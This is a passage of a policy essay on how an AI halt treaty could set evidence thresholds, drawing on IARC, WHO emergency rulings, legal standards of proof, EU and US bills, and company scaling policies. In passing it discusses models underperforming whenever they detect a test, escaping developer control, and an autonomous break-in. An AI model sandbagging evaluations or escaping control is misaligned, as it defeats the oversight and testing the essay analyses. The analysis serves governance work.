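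IARC also allows a working group to depart from the table "exceptionally" if it explains why. An AI panel would need a similar exception because no table can anticipate every case, but every developer facing a halt would claim that the exception applied to it. The treaty could allow departures only in the direction that risks the error its members fear less.

For an AI panel, the streams might be benchmark results (scores on standard tests), human trials (which compare people working with and without the model) and incidents outside testing. The grades could look like this:

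| Stream | Sufficient | Limited | Suggests absence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | The model passes several realistic, unseen tests run by independent teams | It passes one, or may have seen the answers | It fails all of them with the best tools, and checks find no sign of hiding |
| Human trials | Two trials show at least the amount of help the treaty specifies | One trial does, or the true effect may be smaller | Large trials show clearly less help than that |
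| Incidents | Logs show that the model did it without human direction | The logs are incomplete, or a person may have directed key steps | Not available, since an unreleased model has had few chances to cause one |

The ruling would be yes if the evidence from human trials or incidents was sufficient, or if the evidence from benchmarks was sufficient and the evidence from trials or incidents was at least limited. It would be no if the evidence from both benchmarks and trials suggested the capability was absent and no incident evidence was graded limited or higher. All other cases would get the default ruling. Abilities that need no human user, such as designing a successor, would need a separate table that leaves out human trials.

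On the UN panel's account, the break-in at Hugging Face would probably count as sufficient evidence of an ability such as "getting into another company's systems without human direction". The evidence on biological weapons is harder to grade. One impressive test result and one recent trial using stand-in tasks would probably each count as limited, so the default would apply. This is the same problem as with aspartame, and negotiators could fix it by counting two limited grades as a yes.

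A bigger weakness is that the streams may not be independent. Rat experiments and surveys of human diets tend to go wrong for different reasons, so agreement between them is strong evidence. Benchmarks and human trials of an AI model could both fail for the same reason, for example if the model performs below its ability whenever it detects a test. If each misses an ability 20% of the time, both miss it 4% of the time when the causes are unrelated, but 20% of the time when the cause is always the same. Two streams that suggest the ability is absent should therefore produce a "no" only if the testers have also checked for causes of failure that would affect both.

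## WHO emergency declarations by divided committees

IARC can leave an agent "not classifiable" for decades, but its parent body, WHO, has to answer yes or no while an epidemic may be spreading. Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), which bind almost every country, an Emergency Committee of outside experts advises WHO's Director-General, who alone decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". WHO has therefore been able to rule even when the experts disagreed.

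### Two tests

The first test, in Annex 2 of the IHR, settles when a government must tell WHO about an outbreak. It consists of four questions:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A government that answers yes to any two of the four questions must notify WHO within 24 hours. Officials still have to judge what counts as "serious" or "significant", but they don't have to weigh the answers against one another, and doubt about two questions doesn't delay a notification based on the other two. The bar can be this low because a needless notification does little harm. WHO generally keeps the details from other governments at this stage.

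Under the second test, which is for the emergency itself, the event must be extraordinary, pose a health risk to other countries through international spread, and potentially require a coordinated international response. This definition contains no number and no rule for counting answers.

The committee's advice is only one of five things the Director-General has to consider, along with information from the affected countries, the Annex 2 questions, the scientific evidence, and an assessment of the risks to health and international traffic. The Director-General also picks the committee's members from a roster. The IHR provide majority voting and a right to publish dissents for the WHO panel that reviews how the regulations work, but not for the Emergency Committee.

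After declaring an emergency, the Director-General issues recommendations, which aren't binding and expire after three months unless renewed. A halt trigger would bind its parties, so a wrong ruling, whether yes or no, would usually matter more.

Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus was Director-General for every ruling in the table.

| Outbreak | Committee met | Advice | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola | October 2018 | No | No |
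| Ebola | 12 April 2019 | No, almost unanimously | No |
| Ebola | 14 June 2019 | No | No |
| Ebola | 17 July 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | 22–23 January 2020 | Divided, no | No |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | Yes | Yes |
| Mpox | 23 June 2022 | No, by a majority | No |
| Mpox | 21 July 2022 | Nine against, six in favour | Yes |
| Ebola | 19 May 2026 | Yes, after the ruling | Yes, on 17 May |

### Ebola and the consequences of declaring

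The first of these outbreaks began in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in August 2018. In April 2019, the committee's chair, Robert Steffen, said the members had decided "almost unanimously" against a declaration (WHO, 2019). His reasons were that an outbreak that stays within a country is "by definition, not an issue of international concern" (quoted in Medical Brief's *WHO criticised over not declaring public health emergency in DRC*) and that a declaration would bring no added benefit.

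The first reason no longer applied in June, when infected travellers crossed into Uganda, but the committee still advised against a declaration. Tedros announced that the outbreak did not meet the criteria, according to Healio's *Ebola outbreak not an international health emergency despite deaths in Uganda* (2019). The acting chair, Preben Aavitsland, gave a different explanation in Medical Xpress's *WHO under pressure over Ebola response* (2019). He said the committee saw "really nothing to gain" from a declaration and potentially a lot to lose, because he worried that airlines would stop flights and governments would close borders.

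Outside experts objected to the committee's decision. Gostin (2019), a health-law scholar at Georgetown University, wrote that the committee should have recommended a declaration because other countries were showing no urgency. Jeremy Farrar, then director of the research charity Wellcome, argued that a declaration would have brought political support and money. The two sides disagreed about what a declaration would do, and neither needed to dispute the case counts to make its argument.

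An adviser who expects a declaration to close borders and hamper the response should say so. But the definition of an emergency includes neither the benefits nor the harms of declaring one, so when advisers said no because of the harms, their answer was reported as a finding that the outbreak did not meet the criteria. An AI panel that feared the economic damage of a halt could do the same by reporting that a model lacks an ability when its members actually think stopping would be a mistake, which would leave outsiders with a false belief about the model.

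In July a man with Ebola travelled to Goma, a city with an international airport, and died. No further cases had appeared there when the committee met. WHO still rated the global risk as low, and Steffen still called the outbreak a regional emergency and not a global threat, as quoted in Healio's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC a global public health emergency* (2019). This time the committee advised declaring an international emergency. It reasoned that the outbreak required a coordinated international response and therefore met the conditions, according to WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2019). It also complained that other countries had not sent enough money or people, despite earlier requests.

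By then there had been 2,512 confirmed or probable cases. The Goma case added a real danger, but the committee had also changed how it handled the consequences of a declaration. It still expected some harm, so it advised every country to keep its borders open. That seems the better approach, because it let the committee decide whether the outbreak met the definition and address the side effects separately.

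It is hard to tell whether the earlier refusals did much harm. According to Devex's *WHO declares global public health emergency in DRC Ebola outbreak*, Tedros said he knew of no donor that had withheld money because there was no declaration, but he added that donors could no longer use that excuse.

### COVID-19 and missing facts

On 22 January 2020 the committee split over the new coronavirus, and Tedros asked it to meet again the next day because he needed more information, according to Healio's *WHO delays decision on declaring an emergency over Wuhan coronavirus* (2020). By the 23rd, China had 557 confirmed cases and a few other countries had imported cases. The committee advised against declaring an emergency, although its members agreed that the situation was urgent and that they should meet again within days.

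Committee members disagreed partly about facts, above all how readily the virus would spread outside China, and partly about having to give a yes-or-no answer. WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) reports that several members considered it too early to declare an emergency when those were the only choices, and that the committee asked WHO to consider adding an intermediate level of alert.

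A week later the facts were clearer. WHO (2020) counted 7,711 confirmed cases in China and 83 in 18 other countries, and the virus had spread from person to person in three of those countries. On 30 January the committee advised declaring an emergency, and Tedros did so the same day.

Waiting produced better evidence, but China's confirmed cases rose about fourteenfold that week, partly because testing was catching up. Nobody knows how much an earlier declaration would have helped, since many governments did little in the weeks after the actual one. A short adjournment helps when members disagree about facts, and a halt treaty could similarly allow a fixed period for extra testing. An adjournment wouldn't have helped with Ebola in June 2019, when the committee's main worry was that a declaration would lead countries to restrict flights and close borders.

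### Mpox and a ruling without a majority

From May 2022, mpox spread widely outside the parts of Africa where it was endemic. In June, most of the committee thought the outbreak was not an emergency, and Tedros agreed. By the time WHO called a second meeting in July, it knew of 9,200 cases in 63 countries, Medical Xpress (2022) reported.

At that meeting, members disagreed about the facts, the criteria and the consequences. WHO (2022) published both sides' reasons. Members who opposed a declaration said that WHO's rating of the global risk had not changed since June and that cases seemed to be levelling off in some countries. They also feared that a declaration would add to the stigma faced by men who have sex with men, who made up most of the patients. Members in favour thought the outbreak met every part of the definition, and expected further waves if the virus reached other groups.

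Nine committee members opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it, but Tedros declared one on 23 July. According to WHO (2022), he said the outbreak had spread rapidly through new modes of transmission, scientists understood too little about them, and the outbreak met the criteria for an emergency. He was therefore willing to declare an emergency despite missing knowledge, whereas EPA in 2003 had used missing knowledge to justify refusing to regulate.

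When WHO declared monkeypox an emergency, it rated the risk as moderate globally and high in Europe, according to PAHO's *WHO Director-General declares monkeypox outbreak a public health emergency of international concern*. In June, it had given the same global rating but had not declared an emergency. In July 2019, it had declared one for Ebola with a global rating of "low", though the regional risk was very high. A graded statement about risk evidently doesn't determine the ruling unless a rule connects the two, and the IHR contain no such rule.

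### Whether a middle level would help

Critics of the single level argue that it delays action. A committee that is worried but unsure has to choose between declaring an emergency and officially declining to, which governments may take as permission to relax. In June 2019 Tedros tried to get around this by saying that the Ebola outbreak was "very much an emergency", though not the kind defined in the IHR. An intermediate level would let WHO issue that warning formally, and perhaps weeks earlier.

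Those who prefer one level reply that every extra level weakens the signal. Governments could treat the middle level as a reason to wait for the top one, and a divided committee could choose it whenever a yes looked controversial. Even a full emergency declaration doesn't reliably get a response. AP (2026) reported that, according to experts at the time, declaring another mpox emergency in 2024 did little to get tests, medicines and vaccines to affected countries quickly.

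For a halt trigger, the threshold formula shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a false halt costs 1 and a missed crossing costs 9, so that a panel with only two options should halt above 10%. Now add a middle ruling, under which training continues with outside inspectors present. Suppose it costs 0.1 if the model lacks the ability, and prevents a third of the harm if the model has it, leaving a loss of 6. If p is the probability that the model has the ability, the expected losses are:

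- continue: 9p
- inspect: 0.1 × (1 − p) + 6p
- halt: 1 − p

Inspecting is better than continuing when 0.1 × (1 − p) < 3p, which means p is above 0.1/3.1, or about 3%. Halting is better than inspecting when 0.9 × (1 − p) < 6p, which means p is above 0.9/6.9, or about 13%.

| Probability of the ability | Best of two options | Best of three options |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Continue | Continue |
| 5% | Continue | Inspect |
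| 12% | Halt | Inspect |
| 20% | Halt | Halt |

With the middle level, the panel first acts at 3% instead of 10%, as critics of a single level want, but doesn't halt until 13%, as defenders fear. With these figures, the trade is worth making. But if the inspectors would prevent nothing, the middle level only gives a nervous panel a way to avoid deciding whether to halt. A treaty should therefore add a middle level only if it comes with an action that reduces the harm.

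### What the 2024 amendments changed

WHO's member states amended the IHR in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The states added a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", but rejected a proposed "early action alert" for events short of an emergency.

The European Commission's *ANNEX to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) defines a pandemic emergency as an international emergency that is caused by a communicable disease and meets four further conditions. It must have spread widely across several countries, exceed what their health systems can handle, and cause substantial social or economic disruption, though a high risk of any of these is enough to meet that condition. It must also require rapid international action that involves whole governments and societies.

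Requiring all four conditions makes this test much stricter than Annex 2, which needs only two yes answers. If each of four conditions had an independent 50% chance of holding, at least two would hold 69% of the time and all four 6%. In a pandemic the conditions tend to occur together, so the real gap is smaller. Still, drafters who require several conditions at once may set a much higher threshold than they realise.

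The new level doesn't solve the problem the committee had in January 2020, when its members wanted a level below a full emergency. It also has little effect of its own on the response. The amended IHR require WHO to work towards fair access to vaccines, tests and other products at both levels.

The amended rules were tested in May 2026, when another Ebola outbreak, caused by the Bundibugyo virus, reached Uganda from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. On 17 May Tedros ruled that it was an international emergency but not a pandemic emergency. There were ten confirmed and 246 suspected cases. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) acknowledges "significant uncertainties" about how many people had the disease and how far it had spread. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the true outbreak was much larger, and there was no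 approved vaccine or treatment.

Tedros declared the emergency before convening the committee, which he said no Director-General had done before (WHO, 2026). The committee met two days later and agreed with both parts of the ruling.

This was much faster than in 2018–19, but probably not because of the amendments. The IHR already allowed a Director-General who agreed with the affected countries to rule first and then consult the committee about recommendations, and the amendments changed only a few words of that provision. Their visible effect was that Tedros also had to decide whether there was a pandemic emergency, and he decided there was not.

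The outbreak kept spreading after the declaration. By 17 November the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and the virus had reached Kenya and Nigeria. This makes the early decision to declare an emergency look like a sound judgment of the danger. It doesn't show whether declaring early saved lives, because nobody can observe the same outbreak without the declaration.

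Eleven countries, including the United States and Germany, rejected the amendments, some only until their parliaments approve them. If an AI treaty updated its thresholds this way, its members could end up bound by different versions, and developers would have a reason to train in the country with the weakest thresholds.

### Who holds the threshold

If the IHR had bound Tedros to the committee's majority, he would have had to rule in July 2022 that mpox was not an emergency. A consensus requirement might have prevented any ruling. Separating the advice from the ruling avoids that deadlock and lets experts disagree in public without having to settle on shared wording.

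The drawback is that one person sets the decision threshold. Nobody outside WHO can say how probable international spread had to be before Tedros would rule yes, or whether another Director-General would have overruled the nine members. The IHR require the Director-General to publish the committee's views and the supporting evidence, so critics can see when a ruling departs from the advice, but they can't show that it broke a rule.

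The person ruling is also open to pressure. WHO's member states elect the Director-General, who has to consult the affected country before declaring an emergency. The IHR limit how much that country can stall. If it and the Director-General don't agree within 48 hours, the matter goes to the committee, and the country can't ask the committee to postpone its meeting. A halt treaty needs similar limits, because a government whose leading developer faces a halt has a strong reason to ask for more time.

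Negotiators could keep the separation without leaving the threshold to one official. The treaty would fix the threshold, each panel member would publish a probability, and the official would combine the probabilities by a preset method. That would work when members disagree about facts, but if they disagree about how to define the capability, averaging their probabilities would mix answers to different questions. Someone with authority over the treaty's text should therefore settle the definition first.

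If members will only vote yes or no, the treaty can specify how many yes votes are enough. Six yes votes out of 15 would fall short of a majority but satisfy a one-third rule. The one-third rule suits parties who fear missing a crossed threshold more than halting work by mistake, provided that they also prevent any one government from choosing a third of the panel.

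## How sure an authority must be under AI laws and bills

The International Health Regulations (IHR) don't say how sure the WHO Director-General must be before declaring an emergency. Courts have long had names for such levels of certainty, which they call standards of proof. A standard of proof is a decision threshold written in words. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence falls short, as a default ruling does in a halt rule.

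### Legal phrases and probabilities

Charles Weiss, a science-policy scholar, suggested in *Expressing Scientific Uncertainty* (2003) that scientists use the courts' terms to express how certain they are. His scale ranks the standards of American law from a hunch to proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and pairs each with a degree of scientific certainty. The table lists five of these standards, each with a rough scientific equivalent and an action it permits in American law.

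| Legal standard | Scientific equivalent | Permitted action |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Possible | Stopping and frisking someone |
| Probable cause | Plausible | Arrest, or a search warrant |
| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not | Awarding damages |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Close to proven | Ending a parent's rights over a child |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Proven | Criminal conviction |

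More severe actions require more certainty. A treaty could copy this by allowing extra tests of a model on suspicion alone but requiring much more certainty before a year-long halt.

But the pattern depends on how bad the opposite mistake would be. Criminal law requires near-certainty because it treats a wrongful conviction as much worse than a wrongful acquittal. With AI, failing to notice that a model has crossed a capability threshold may be worse than halting it wrongly. A halt, though severe, could then be justified at a decision threshold such as 10%, which is closer to suspicion than to proof. Negotiators who considered only the severity of a halt would set the bar far too high.

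"More likely than not" means a probability above 50%, which is the right threshold when both errors are equally bad. The stricter phrases are much vaguer. *Legal Standards by the Numbers* describes a court that relied on a survey of judges about "beyond a reasonable doubt". A third of the judges surveyed put it at 80%, yet the court wrote that very few judges, if any, would convict at 80%, and that all would consider 70% inadequate. A dissenting judge called quantifying the standard "a search for fool's gold". The choice of number matters because a threshold of 80% implies that a wrongful conviction is four times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and 95% implies that it is 19 times as bad.

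When researchers defined three standards of proof for jurors as percentages, verdicts for plaintiffs became rarer as the standard rose. When they used the usual legal definitions without percentages, stricter standards did not have that effect. This is a good reason to put a percentage in a treaty, whatever judges think of the practice.

Some philosophers of law deny that a standard of proof can be expressed as a percentage. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 people at a concert climbed the fence to get in. A randomly chosen attendee is 90% likely to have climbed it, but most people would object to fining him, because none of the evidence is about him in particular. A developer could likewise object to a halt based on how similar models had turned out. That objection seems weaker, because a halt is a precaution, not a punishment, and the record of similar models is real evidence of danger.

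### "Reason to suspect" in the EU

Article 90 of the EU's AI Act sets a standard near the bottom of Weiss's scale. A scientific panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office when the panel has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for "systemic risk", a category with stricter duties. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

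The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members for an alert. The panel has 60 members, so 31 must vote for it, and a member who stays away in effect votes no. The panel's own rules may also provide for a "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless somebody objects in time, so a member who doesn't respond in effect supports it.

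A majority vote can cancel out a low standard, because the result depends on the median member's estimate, however high the minority's estimates are. Suppose "reason to suspect" means a probability of at least 15%. If 29 members put the risk at 40% and 31 put it at 5%, the average is about 22%, but there is no alert.

The alert must name a contact at the developer, describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and include anything else the panel considers relevant. It doesn't have to include a probability or confidence level, so the AI Office may not learn how sure the members are that a risk exists.

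The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert, and an alert isn't complete until any further information the office requests has arrived. The office then either closes the alert or, after informing a board of member states, uses its powers under Articles 91 to 93. It can demand documents, evaluate the model, and ask the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but the listed powers don't include stopping a training run. A developer that refuses can be fined. The office can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so the standard rises with the severity of the action, as on Weiss's scale.

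If the evidence is inconclusive, the office can close the alert and the model stays on the market. The regulation requires the office to give reasons when it refuses a panel member's request for information, but not when it closes an alert. Requests for information also have a lower threshold than alerts. A member whom the Commission has put in charge of a task can ask for a developer's documents with the backing of only a third of the panel, or 20 members. The lower threshold seems right, because the panel often can't find firmer evidence for a suspicion without those documents.

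The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page reports that the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about recent losses of control and self-improving AI. As of 5 November, the page mentions no qualified alert, but one could exist, since the panel sends alerts through a secure channel and they may contain confidential material. If the panel has sent none, the standard of proof is probably not the reason. OpenAI and Hugging Face had both acknowledged the summer's break-in, which should be enough to justify suspicion. Members may have thought an alert pointless because the AI Office already knew.

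### A judge or a cabinet secretary

Two U.S. federal proposals define catastrophe in almost the same way, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, but they differ on whom the government has to convince.

Anthropic circulated the first in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its main test, which would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of such a catastrophe through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

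To block the model, Commerce would then have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The government would therefore bear the burden of proof, and the model would stay available if the evidence were inconclusive.

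The judge would also have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model alone. EPA did the opposite in 2009 and ignored the cost of regulating. Dropping M, the harm from a missed crossing, from the threshold formula F / (F + M) raises the threshold to 100%. A judge who had just heard evidence of an imminent catastrophe would be unlikely to ignore it, but the draft's wording favors refusing the order.

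The main rival is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It gives the ruling to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's "development, deployment, or internal use". Since development includes training, this is a true halt power. It works in two stages:

1. The Secretary may issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk, even before any technical assessment. The order lapses after 45 days at the latest. The developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
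2. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lapses after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

A developer can challenge a final order in court, but the judge may overturn it only on limited grounds, such as that it was "arbitrary" or "capricious". In practice, the burden then moves to the developer. The bill doesn't say how much evidence is "adequate". Federal contracting rules, which require "adequate evidence" to suspend a contractor, define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief. If hearing officers used that definition, the standard would be close to probable cause, well below 50% certainty.

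The Secretary never has to issue an order. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office states that licensed verifiers who find an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours "for consideration". A provisional order can pause the activity for up to 45 days. If the evidence is still inconclusive then, the order expires, and the Secretary can't issue another against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed.

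The FRONTIER Act closes one loophole that the endangerment finding exposed. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, an order also covers modified copies of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. But the bill applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials may raise that threshold but not lower it, so it would not cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

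### A probability inside a probability

Under both proposals, the authority must decide whether a *risk* exists, and the risk has its own probability. Suppose a judge is 90% sure that one model carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, and 5% sure that another carries a 90% chance. If the models are otherwise harmless, each has a 4.5% overall chance of causing a catastrophe (0.90 × 0.05). A judge who asks whether a material risk more likely than not exists would block the first model, if 5% counts as material, and clear the second.

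A halt panel would struggle most with models like the second, which probably lacks the dangerous ability but would be disastrous if it had it. A high standard of proof that the risk exists excludes such cases, however low the bar for what counts as a risk.

"Imminent" raises a similar problem, because in ordinary speech an imminent danger is about to happen, and a model still in training rarely seems to pose one. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now but the harm can be years away, so a Secretary could act on a model that is able to cause the harm but hasn't done so. If a judge gave the word its ordinary meaning under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to wait until the harm was close.

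Neither list of catastrophes includes an AI that designs its own successor. Such a model would count only if it led to one of the listed harms, for example by escaping its developer's control.

### California's emergency powers

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, recommends a power to cap the development and use of "recursive self-improvement", in which a model can design its successor without human input. It also recommends independent testing throughout training and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

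The governor's announcement assigns these powers to "the state" without naming an official. It doesn't define an emergency, set a standard of proof, or specify who bears the burden of proof or what happens if experts can't agree. Some of these gaps are normal in recommendations that aren't yet a bill. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* criticises both the state and federal proposals for leaving unclear what evidence would trigger a shutdown. As of 23 November, none of these proposals was law.

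Congress could also override parts of California's plan. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding their own rules on independent testing of frontier models for catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft goes further. Hashim reports that it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds.

| Power | Who rules | Standard | Who bears the burden | If the evidence is inconclusive |
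|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU alert | Majority of the panel | "Reason to suspect" | Panel, which must give reasons | No alert, or the AI Office closes it |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge | Foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe | Commerce Department | Model stays available |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Secretary of Commerce | Preliminary determination, then "adequate evidence" | Secretary | Order lapses within 45 days |
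| FRONTIER Act, final order | Secretary of Commerce | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary first, developer in court | No order, or no renewal |
| California's shutdown power | "The state" | "Emergency" | Open | Open |

If a panel puts the probability at 20% that a model can escape its developer's control and cause a catastrophe, that would probably justify an EU alert. It might also support a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, if "adequate evidence" means a reasonable belief. A judge under Anthropic's draft would probably refuse to block the model, unless the government could persuade the court that a 20% chance is itself the imminent risk.

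### Small steps on weak evidence

A low standard with a limited consequence can be better than a high standard with a severe one, and the threshold formula shows when. Suppose a false halt of one year costs 1 and a missed crossing costs 9, which gives a threshold of 10% for the year-long halt. A 45-day halt costs about an eighth as much, or 0.125. Suppose testers use the 45 days to look for the ability and, if it is there, find it half the time. A longer halt then follows and prevents the harm, so the short halt saves 4.5 on average when the ability is present. It is worth ordering when the probability is above

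0.125 / (0.125 + 4.5) = 2.7%

At a probability of 5%, the government should order the short halt but not the long one.

The low threshold depends entirely on the testing. If testers would find the ability only one time in 100, the short halt saves only 0.09, and the threshold rises to 0.125/0.215, or 58%. The value of an EU alert also depends on testing. An alert burdens the developer very little, so suspicion is enough to justify one, but it achieves very little if the AI Office closes it without testing the model.

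### Arbitrary halts and late proof

People who fear arbitrary halts have good reason to dislike the FRONTIER Act's first stage. The Secretary is a political appointee who must consult the department's official for AI security but can ignore the advice. The Secretary also picks the hearing officer, and with a narrow exception, courts can't review a provisional order until a final one is issued. Forty-five days is a long time in a race between AI companies. An administration could use the power against a developer it dislikes, and rulings could change with the president, as EPA's position on greenhouse gases did.

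Hashim reads Anthropic's draft as the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" has already targeted. A judge is much better protected from that kind of political pressure. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft as a partial translation of the company's existing policy proposals, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that some newer ideas, including those on pacing AI development, were not yet ready for legislative language, and that Anthropic would revise the wording on state laws.

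People on the other side fear that proof will come too late. Newsom presented California's plan as a refusal to wait "until it is too late", and Hashim argues that Anthropic's draft makes a dangerous model very hard to block. The government would have to prove an imminent catastrophe to a generalist judge, using evidence that the developer mostly holds. That evidence might also be thin, because the draft lets evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". An evaluator chosen because its audits are easy is unlikely to report an imminent catastrophe, whether within 72 hours or later.

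This side should worry about discretion too, because a Secretary who can halt a model on weak evidence can also ignore strong evidence. A halt law could require the Secretary to answer every referral by a fixed date. It could also require the Secretary to give reasons, as *Massachusetts v. EPA* required of the EPA.

The two fears are easier to reconcile than the dispute over the bills suggests, because they mostly concern different stages. An official could order a short halt on suspicion, and a court could decide whether to extend it. That would preserve the speed of the FRONTIER Act and the independent judge Anthropic proposes. It is harder to decide who should bear the burden of proof in court. Putting it on the government rewards weak testing, as a default ruling of no does, but putting it on the developer may require the developer to prove a negative. Some AI companies have already accepted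 a version of that burden in their own safety policies.

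## AI company rulings based on what tests could not rule out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set capability thresholds for the company's models and tied each one to a set of safeguards. To keep a new model on the weaker safeguards, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach the next threshold. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold. The default ruling was therefore yes, which led to stronger safeguards but not directly to a halt.

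Making the case took four steps. Anthropic had to work out how someone might use the model to do great harm, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, check that attackers with realistic resources couldn't get more out of it, and forecast how far its scores might rise before the next round of tests. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" then decided whether the case was good enough, so Anthropic judged whether it had met its own burden of proof. The policy did not define "unlikely" as a numerical probability.

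### Two precautionary findings in 2025

Anthropic acted on this default when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. A model that reached it needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards.

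Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks for weapons work, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. It had not decided that the model needed these safeguards, and it reserved the right to remove them if further testing showed they were unnecessary. The tests still showed differences between models, as Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller step up from Sonnet 3.7, did not come near the threshold.

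The safeguards included separate AI models that monitored conversations and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic had decided to build them after launching Sonnet 3.7, before it knew whether the next model would need them. By the time the tests of Opus 4 proved inconclusive, ruling yes required fairly little extra work.

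OpenAI made a similar finding in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its user. OpenAI calls a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. The evidence for ChatGPT agent was mixed. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the system could give such help, but would treat it as High anyway.

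| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | Above the human average of 40%, but so was the much older GPT-4o |
| Fixing faulty lab protocols | Best of the models tested, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | Above 63%, a score that beats most PhD-level experts, but below the experts' consensus answers at 80% |
| Ten very hard questions that needed a literature search | 4 right, against an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier o3 model |
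| Trials by seven outside experts | Large time savings for trained users, but errors that could set back a semi-experienced attacker by months |

OpenAI also argued from the trend. Its earlier models had been on the cusp of High, and the improvements since then, though each looked minor, could together push a model past the threshold. This is a good argument, and it applies to any panel that compares each model only with the one before. Suppose the probability that a model has the ability starts at 4% and rises by two percentage points with each release. No single increase looks alarming, but after five more releases the probability is 14%.

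In a social media post quoted by Fortune (2025), Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that releasing the system without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though nobody could be sure it was dangerous. OpenAI then gave the same reason, in nearly the same words, for treating GPT-5 as High. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, praised the approach as a model for other developers.

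A High ruling is also supposed to bring stronger security, but *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on the system card, objects that OpenAI's security standard is so vague that a claim to have met it is "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". A cautious ruling is worth less if outsiders can't check that the company took the security measures it requires.

### Google's early warnings

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. It also sets lower "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn the company that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. After an alert, the company examines how close the model is and plans a response, which usually means adding safeguards.

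The gap between the alert and the critical level gives Google time to prepare, much as early work on ASL-3 did for Anthropic. It also lets testers use easier tests, since they can raise an alert without proving that the model is dangerous.

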